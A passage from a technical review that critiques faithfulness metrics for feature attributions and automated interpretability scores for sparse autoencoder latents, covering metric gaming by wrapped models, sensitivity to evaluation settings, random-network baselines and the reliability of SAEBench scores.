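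People want to know why a model classifies real reviews as it does, and on real reviews the wrapper only passes on the original model's answers. The scores could still be called correct for the wrapped model, since its confidence does collapse when someone deletes those words, but that collapse doesn't explain how it classifies real reviews.

The wrapper is a problem for comparisons between models and for benchmarks where developers submit both a model and its explanations. It doesn't affect a researcher who compares explanation methods on a single untampered model. Hsia and colleagues showed that such a wrapper is possible, but did not report that any developer had used one. Still, two models trained without any manipulation can agree on real reviews and react differently to damaged ones, which would also change their scores, though less.

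Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a metric that avoids running the original model on damaged text. It uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked reviews, to test whether the label can be recovered from the explanation alone. It is meant partly to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, such as selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". The researchers took the original model's prediction for each review and selected the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. The separate model recovered the label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original model's 92.5% to pass the test, although the selected words had no connection to how the original model works.

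### Scores that depend on the model

Comparisons between models can mislead even when nobody interferes. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that simply add up fixed contributions from four features. (AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the averaged drop described earlier.) The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. A perfect explanation lists them in that order, and deleting them one by one gives these total drops:

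| | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are completely faithful, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly on one feature. The best achievable scores for trained language models differ even more, averaging about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on short restaurant and business reviews. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared such scores across models.

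Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could get, and to report where the explanation's score falls between them. Both perfect explanations above then score 1. Across five data sets, this correction often changed which models ranked as most faithful but had less effect on the ranking of explanation methods within a model. It doesn't solve the masked-input problem, because the lowest and highest scores are computed from the same masked texts.

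### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah asked why anyone who trusts these metrics would use LIME or SHAP instead of searching directly for the explanation with the highest score. Trying every ordering is impossible for a sentence of 19 words, the average length in their film-review data, so they used a *beam search*. It tries each word in first place and keeps the 100 best choices, then tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked every word.

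The search scored 0.720 on the metric it optimized, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. LIME came second with 0.649, and random rankings scored 0.006. A version of the search that kept only one partial ranking at each step still beat LIME and took less than a tenth of the time.

The obvious worry is Goodhart's law, so Zhou and Shah also tried four scores that the search had not optimised.

| Score | Search | LIME | Occlusion | Random |
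|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that change when the top word goes (higher is better) | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of words to delete before the prediction changes (lower is better) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
| Correlation between a word's rank and the effect of deleting it (higher is better) | 0.438 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| How steadily confidence rises as words return, least important first (higher is better) | 0.423 | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.599 |

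The search did well on the first three. Random rankings scored best on the last one, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the metric. Explanations usually rank words that count against the prediction as least important. The metric adds those words first, which lowers the model's confidence before the other words raise it, and that initial drop lowers a good explanation's score.

These results are evidence against overfitting to one formula, but all four scores are computed by deleting or restoring words, so they share the target's weaknesses. Occlusion's perfect correlation also follows from its definition, since it ranks words by the effect of deleting them.

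Zhou and Shah's more informative test used models whose reasons they had planted. They gave reviews random labels, inserted text that depended on the label, such as "terrible" or "excellent", and trained a new model on these reviews. The model could do well only by using the inserted text, and the explanation methods were not told what that text was. When the insertion was a single word, the search, LIME and occlusion all found every planted word. When it was a whole sentence, the search put 67% of the planted words at the top, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for the simplest gradient method. The gradient method did this despite scoring only 0.218 on the search's target, the lowest of any method except random ranking.

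Zhou and Shah conclude that searching for the best score is legitimate and recommend it to practitioners. Their evidence shows that optimising the score can produce useful explanations of an ordinary model. But the planted-sentence test shows that an explanation can score much higher without being more faithful. The study covered only one sentiment model and one family of reviews. Zhou and Shah would prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people with practical tasks.

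A recent version of the idea trains a network to produce high-scoring heat maps directly. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) scored heat maps by adding an image's pixels in order of importance, then removing them in the same order, and comparing the model's confidence as the pixels changed. Their method had the best average score over four image classifiers, 0.494, though it came fifth on one of them. It also did well on a score it had not optimised directly, the share of the image that must be hidden, in ranked order, to change a classifier's prediction. For one classifier, this share was 17%, against 24% for the older method RISE.

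Møller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores depended on what replaced the hidden pixels, ranging from 0.47 with black to 0.26 with a blurred copy of the image, but the ranking of three methods stayed the same. Their network was trained on the same three kinds of replacement used in this check (black, blurred and noisy), so the result doesn't show how the network would perform with other kinds.

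### Changing the evaluation settings

A researcher can also alter a ranking without changing the model or the explanations. Pixel-deletion tests require choosing how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the attributions first. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) varied these settings within the range used in published studies. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), saliency and KernelSHAP on handwritten digits, clothing, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs.

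Lower scores are better here, because confidence should fall quickly when the important pixels go. On the digits, LRP came last with 25.19 when random noise replaced the pixels, behind saliency with 20.23 and KernelSHAP with 23.94. When blurring replaced the noise, LRP came first with 19.31, and the other two scored 22.96 and 24.87. On the chest X-rays, the researchers could make any of the three methods win:

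| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Scores can be meaningfully compared only within a row. Confidence can't exceed 1, so scores of about 20 must be totals over many steps. Removing twice as many pixels at a time halves the number of steps and lowers the total for every method. This probably explains part of the largest improvements that Wickstrøm and colleagues report for single methods, such as LRP's fall from 25.20 to 7.86 on the digits. It can't explain the changes in ranking, because all methods in a row use the same settings.

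Manipulating the settings did not always work. On ImageNet, saliency won under the standard settings and under each of the three sets chosen to favour a particular method, though in one case its lead over KernelSHAP shrank to 0.45 (74.21 against 74.66).

To fix this, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Across all four data sets, LRP had an average rank of 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, where lower is better. These gaps are small compared with the variation between settings, which had a standard deviation of about 0.3 for KernelSHAP and saliency. Saliency had the worst average rank on ImageNet, so it must have ranked poorly under many of the settings outside the four comparisons above.

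Averaging across settings makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but somebody still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and a poor setting counts as much as a good one. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and calculating them takes far more computation than a single evaluation.

### Agreement between metrics and between images

Metrics that measure faithfulness should rank explanation methods in much the same order. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics which gradually alter pixels tend to agree with one another, but that ROAD, a metric designed to reduce the masked-input problem, correlated negatively with them. ROAD, the older metrics, or both must therefore measure faithfulness poorly in these tests, and the correlation can't show which. Agreement among the older metrics is weak evidence in their favour, because they all damage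 images in similar ways.

A strong correlation between two faithfulness scores can be a bad sign. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) compared nine attribution methods on twelve image classifiers and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between insertion and deletion scores. A good heat map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so heat maps that did well on one usually did badly on the other. Both scores rose with the classifier's confidence in the image, regardless of the heat map's quality.

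Some metrics favour certain methods by construction. One common test checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a blank baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to have this property pass trivially. It lists this test and deletion among several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness.

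A metric can also rank methods differently from one image to the next. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, treated images as raters in a psychological study and measured how well the images' rankings of the methods agreed. Their metrics use four photographs arranged in a square, two of which show the target class, and measure how much of the attribution for that class falls on those two, without deleting anything.

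On ImageNet, agreement between images ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the metric that all the methods could use, agreement was 0.71 with one classifier and below 0.6 with another, so reliability depended partly on the model. Different metrics usually ranked the methods differently. Fresz and colleagues point out that an explanation consisting of a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score but be useless to a reader.

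### Recent tests on language models

Soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency are meant to reduce the masked-input problem by deleting words at random instead of by rank. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a word that scores 0.9 stays nine times out of ten. Soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that same probability. *Noiser* (2025) evaluated attribution methods for language models by the sum of the two scores.

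In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that soft scores are confounded by how much text an attribution method keeps. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, and a model with more text is more likely to give its original answer. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 for soft sufficiency. Six established methods kept 8 to 21 words and scored 0.032 to 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, scored higher than random attributions, at 0.138.

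They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power that makes their average equal a chosen target. For example, scores of 0.36 and 0.64 average 0.5. Raising them to the power of 1/2 gives 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and they repeat the comparison for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

With the correction, random attributions came last for sufficiency on both language models tested. But for comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods did better than random only when the target was more than half of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need context to do the task or because the methods are wrong about which words matter most. Either way, a metric on which random attributions outscore established methods gives little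 reason to prefer one of those methods to another. The corrected scores also come from inputs unlike natural text, as before.

Researchers have found and partly corrected specific faults, but most evaluations still rely on deletion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces words with a mask symbol, while *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills in deleted pixels with the data set's average colour. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scores are comparable only when the deletions are identical. By that standard, scores from these two methods would not be comparable even on the same data.

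Papers also differ in how much weight they give the scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) says the literature recognises comprehensiveness and sufficiency as "reliable and effective". Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat deletion scores as only one kind of evidence about what a model relies on. They are equally cautious about heat maps that overlap more with the tumour in a medical scan, because the overlap shows which part of the image the explanation highlights, not whether the model used it.

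## Automated scores for explanations of neurons and latents

Feature attributions explain one output at a time, but researchers also try to explain the parts of a network. Single neurons are often hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is that networks give each concept its own combination of neurons, which lets them represent more concepts than they have neurons.

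### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites one layer's activity, a list of numbers x, in terms of *latents*, units that researchers hope will each stand for one concept. Bricken and colleagues mainly studied an SAE with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates how active each latent is:

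aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction dᵢ and adds up the directions in proportion to the activities. The result is an approximation of x:

x̂ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the numbers in both halves to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which keeps most latents at zero for any given input. Suppose a layer of two neurons has activity (3, 4), b is zero, and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reproduce (3, 4) exactly with activities of 3 and 4 on the first two latents, or with an activity of 5 on the third alone. The penalty is 7λ with two latents and 5λ with one, so training favours the single latent. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents.

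This objective does not refer to meaning, so researchers have to check separately whether the latents stand for concepts. In Bricken and colleagues' blind comparison, one author rated neurons and latents on a scale where a score above 8 meant fairly interpretable. The median was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents, but the ratings covered only 162 units.

### Writing and grading a description

SAEs can have millions of latents, far too many to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues introduced an automated method, which they used to label neurons in GPT-2 with the help of GPT-4. It has three steps:

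1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where the latent is active.
2. Show a language model some of the activating passages, with the active words marked, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model that can't see the latent's activity, and test how well it predicts that activity on other passages.

The result of the last step is the description's score. Researchers often average these scores over many latents to grade a whole SAE.

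Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of testing the predictions, including these three:

- **Simulation.** The scoring model predicts how active the latent is on each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the correlation with the true activity.
- **Detection.** The scoring model says whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage.
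- **Fuzzing.** The scoring model sees a passage with some tokens marked, and says whether the latent is active on those tokens.

Suppose the description is "words about going back". On "We must go back now", the latent's true activities are 0, 0, 2, 8 and 0, and the scoring model predicts 0, 0, 5, 5 and 0. The correlation is 30 / √(48 × 30), so the simulation score is about 0.79. For detection and fuzzing, take four passages with one marked word each:

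| Passage (marked word in bold) | Latent active in passage? | Detection answer | Latent active on marked word? | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We must go **back** now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The army had to **retreat** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The **shop** accepts returns | No | Yes | No | No |
| The soup **was** cold | No | No | No | No |

The scoring model got three of four answers right in detection, a score of 0.75, but scored 1 in fuzzing. In detection it mistook returned goods for a return journey. Fuzzing didn't expose this error because the marked word was "shop".

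Different scoring methods can give the same description very different scores. Paulo and colleagues found a latent whose description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The description was good enough for recognising a marked "is", but too vague to show which passages would activate the latent. Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but the correlation between simulation and detection was only 0.44.

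Fuzzing scores also agreed best with human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is convergent evidence that the scores reflect how well descriptions fit the text, but it is not evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

The mix of test passages affects what a score means. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, grades each description by its accuracy on ten random passages and four chosen to activate the latent. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a scoring model that always predicts no activation would be right 71% of the time, compared with 50% on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages.

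### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how a wrong description can get a perfect score. The example is an imaginary neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the share of activating pictures that fit the description. *Precision* is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

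| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the correct description, "pet", from "animal", which is too broad, and precision can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Asking people whether a neuron's most activating pictures fit a description is a common evaluation, but it measures only recall.

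Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. Both start from the correct list of inputs that contain the neuron's concept. The *Missing Labels Test* deletes about half the list at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The *Extra Labels Test* adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

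Only five of 18 metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (IoU), the F1 score (which combines precision and recall as 2PR / (P + R)) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, precision and accuracy failed.

Most failures occurred because neurons and latents are active so rarely. Consider a latent that is active on 10 passages out of 10,000:

| Description | Accuracy on all passages | Expected accuracy, half active and half inactive | F1 |
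|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Half the labels missing | 99.95% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Ten extra labels | 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.67 |

Accuracy on all passages barely changes when a description is too narrow or too broad, because nearly every passage is inactive and correctly labelled. Detection often tests on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, which reveals when a description is too narrow but not when it is too broad. For example, the description "animals" could score almost perfectly for a latent that responds only to dogs, because few random passages mention any animal. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages make the test too easy, and suggest using passages that activate similar latents instead.

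Descriptions that are too narrow can score well when the test uses only the passages that activate a latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for "buffer" and related words. A description written from its strongest passages mentioned only things that separate or protect, while one written from a wider sample also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. In a detection test on passages from the latent's whole range of activity, the narrow description scored 0.74 and the wider one 0.93, a difference that a test on only the strongest passages would not have shown.

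Early simulation scores had a similar weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calculated correlation over five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Correlation passes both label tests on an ordinary sample, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it fails the Extra Labels Test on a mixture like this one.

They also checked the metrics on neurons whose correct labels were known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Ordinary correlation averaged 0.88 and correlation on the mixed sample averaged 0.66, where 1 means that every correct label outscored every incorrect one. Passing the label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric, as with Weyuker's properties.

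### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A description can fit a latent perfectly even if the latent reveals little about what the model learned. Researchers need null models to investigate this, and Paulo and colleagues included two. The median fuzzing score was 0.51 for random descriptions and 0.55 for the latents of an untrained SAE, compared with about 0.76 for a trained SAE. The scores therefore depend on both the description and the SAE's training. But both null models left the language model intact, so they don't test whether the scores depend on its training.

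Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead, then trained SAEs on it in the usual way. They used the Pythia family of open models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

| Version | How it differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | No change |
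| Randomised | Random numbers replace all weights, with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | As above, but keeps the learned numbers that represent each token at the input and output |
| Step 0 | The original starting weights, before any training |
| Control | Trained weights, but fresh noise replaces every token's input representation each time it occurs |

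They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and calculated their fuzzing scores. For different confidence thresholds, they plotted the share of correctly marked examples that the scoring model accepted against the share of wrongly marked examples it accepted. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. A high average fuzzing score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

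The latents did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using *entropy*. If a share pᵢ of a latent's activity falls on token i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, a latent active only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later latents represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. But entropy was also high in the control, where the latents had no consistent link to the text, so entropy by itself doesn't measure abstraction.

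Smaller models provide contrary evidence. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of a one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues report that automated scores in that work also separated trained from random one-layer models. In their own experiments, the gap was wider in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest. They also cite a study of models trained on chess games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. The overlap between trained and random models may therefore depend on model size and the kind of data.

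A possible defence of the scores is that a random network still preserves real structure in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties of the text, most of them zero, and D gives each property a direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover the properties. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks with these steps seemed to preserve the structure or even strengthen it.

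This defence works if the score is meant to measure how easily people can describe a latent, since a latent that is active only on "file" is easy to describe whichever network it comes from. It doesn't work if the score is meant to show that researchers have discovered how a trained model works, because a random network hasn't learned anything for them to discover. Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores can't establish that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

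### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps the random direction it started with, while the encoder learns when to activate it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can change during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
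- **Frozen encoder.** The random weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay fixed. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on three kinds of test, among others. The interpretability test was a detection task with 50 active and 50 inactive passages per latent. In the probing test, they looked for a single latent that could sort texts by a property such as sentiment. In the causal editing test, they swapped latent activities between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people in Paris speak.

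The headline results are 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for full training on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these come from different baselines, and none of the three did equally well on everything. These are the results for one SAE design on one layer of the language model Gemma 2:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
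|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Across three layers from two language models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The remaining comparisons don't show that the versions were equal, because there were only three training runs per version. The interpretability scores came from a single run.

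The interpretability result also depends heavily on which part of the SAE is random. An explanation score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The two decoder baselines still train the encoder, so it is less surprising that their latents are easy to describe. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so scores were lower when the activity patterns themselves were random.

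Directions in the soft-frozen decoder can still partly align with concepts. For example, a direction made of 0.8 parts of its random starting point and 0.6 parts of an unrelated concept's direction satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of matching a given concept exactly, but a partial match could still help. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 in the same situation. Causal editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so most of the performance remained.

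The probing test chose whichever of the 73,728 latents in the Gemma 2 SAE best separated the two groups of texts. With that many latents, some will track a concept by chance, which explains the result.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known concepts. They gave each of 3,200 concepts a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when every concept was equally common.

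This experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well without finding the concepts that produced it. It didn't test explanation scores, because the artificial concepts have no text for an explanation to describe. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to the tests on a real language model, where its frozen versions again performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones.

### Scores based on human annotations

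If people have already labelled the concepts in a data set, researchers can compare latents with the labels without generating a description. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on image models, using bird photographs labelled with attributes such as "striped belly" and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

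Klotz and colleagues' MATCHScore finds the latents that best match each label and averages their F1 scores. Suppose 20 images show a striped belly, and a latent is active on 25 images, including 15 of those 20. Precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75, so F1 is about 0.67. SAEs sometimes split one concept among several latents, so the method can also combine up to three latents and count the group as active if any member is. Larger SAEs offer more chances of an accidental match, so when comparing SAEs of different sizes, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each.

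A latent could match "striped belly" only because striped birds tend to live in forests. To check for this, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a solid belly to a striped one. TAPAScore measures whether the matched latents respond correctly:

TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

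If the latents for "striped" switch on in 60% of pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

Both metrics separated trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activity, and TAPAScore was almost zero for the two null models. Three existing metrics were less reliable. One hardly changed between conditions, another separated them on only one of the two data sets, and the third scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

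These null models are an easier test than Heap and colleagues' random networks. Fuzzing also distinguished a trained SAE from an untrained one, but it failed to distinguish SAEs trained on real language models from SAEs trained on random ones. Klotz and colleagues didn't train SAEs on random image models, so we don't know whether their metrics would pass that test.

The two metrics can also diverge. For TopK on the bird photographs, MATCHScore mostly rose as the SAE grew, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger SAE can therefore have latents that fit the labels better but respond less reliably when the attribute changes. Both scores depend on the quality of the labels, and concepts that nobody labelled don't count toward either.

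### What an explanation score measures

An explanation score measures how well a scoring model can use a particular description of a latent to predict the latent's activity on text, so it depends on the latent, the description and the scoring model. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scoring models gave lower fuzzing and detection scores. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls explanation scoring an indirect measurement of interpretability, because choices about how to generate the description can change the result. It proposes testing the activating passages themselves, for instance by asking a judge to spot a passage that doesn't belong with the others.

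That change would remove the influence of the description, but the test would still cover only the text that activates a latent. Some latents are easier to understand from their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activated it followed no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

To measure such effects, Paulo and colleagues increased a latent's activity while the model wrote and tested whether the resulting text made the description easier to predict. These intervention scores were higher for a trained SAE than for a random one, and had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. A latent with a poor explanation score may therefore still have a clear role in the model. Intervention scores can also mislead, since the effect of forcing the model to repeat one word would be trivially easy to describe.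 Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

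## SAEBench and the reliability of a suite of scores

Explanation scores cover only part of what researchers want from an SAE. Researchers may also want it to keep separate concepts in separate latents, or to let them edit one fact in a model without disturbing others. Most papers on new SAE designs have instead compared how well each design reconstructs a model's activity at a given sparsity. *SAEBench* argues against relying on this comparison, because an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, yet give no insight into the model.

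SAEBench grades SAEs on eight metrics, and its creators applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They decided against an overall score because any weighting of the metrics would be arbitrary. One of the creators, Chanin, later audited six of the scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), testing whether they are repeatable, distinguish between SAEs, and agree with a known ground truth.

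### The six scores

- **Sparse probing.** Researchers find the few latents most closely linked to a property of a text, such as its language, and train a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy, averaged over tasks from five data sets.
- **sae-probes.** This is the same test with 113 data sets and more careful tuning of the classifier.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, and a classifier without the bias would reach 95%, the score is 7/35, or 0.2.
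- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Researchers train one classifier per profession and set the latents that matter most to one of them to zero. If that classifier loses 10 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.08.
- **Explanation score.** This is the detection score for written descriptions, averaged over 1,000 latents.
- **RAVEL.** This is the causal editing test, with edits such as moving Paris to Japan. The main score averages the success of the edit and the preservation of other facts.

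SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the researchers set to zero. *SAEBench* mainly reports results for 20, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

### Repeating the scores on one autoencoder

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on the language model Gemma 2. Only the random seed changed, so any variation in a score is noise. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

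| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |

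The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is unlikely to be noise. If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin multiplies s√2 by 2.78, the 95% cut-off of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96, which gives about 3.93s. For the explanation score this is 3.93 × 0.004, or about 0.016, so scores of 0.84 and 0.85 don't show that one SAE is better. For TPP with 10 latents, the required gap is larger than the average score.

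Averaging several runs helps, but less than Chanin states. He says the multiplier falls to about 1.6 with three runs per SAE and 1.0 with five, but his own formula gives about 2.3 and 1.5. Those values would put the threshold for the explanation score at 0.009 with three runs and 0.006 with five.

The coefficient of variation makes the explanation score look more precise than it is, because it measures the average score from zero, while a judge that always predicts no activity can score 0.71 on this test. The average score is only about 0.125 above that, and the noise is about 3% of that difference, not far from the figure for SCR.

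Changing the seed also leaves most of the procedure fixed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. On the two language models they tested, the reliability of individual latents' detection scores was 0.82 and 0.93 when only the wording changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when the draw of examples changed. The ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

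These results are compatible with Chanin's small standard deviation, because he measured the average over 1,000 latents. If random error moves each latent's score by 0.13, it moves the average by only 0.13/√1000, or about 0.004. A researcher can therefore have a repeatable score for an SAE and still have little idea which of its latents are the most interpretable.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that these four choices together accounted for more variance than the design of the SAE did. For detection on the larger model, the body of text accounted for 50% of the variance and the design for 11%. Some of the text's effect may be real, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. Design's small share may also mean that the SAEs were about equally interpretable.

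### Following the scores through training

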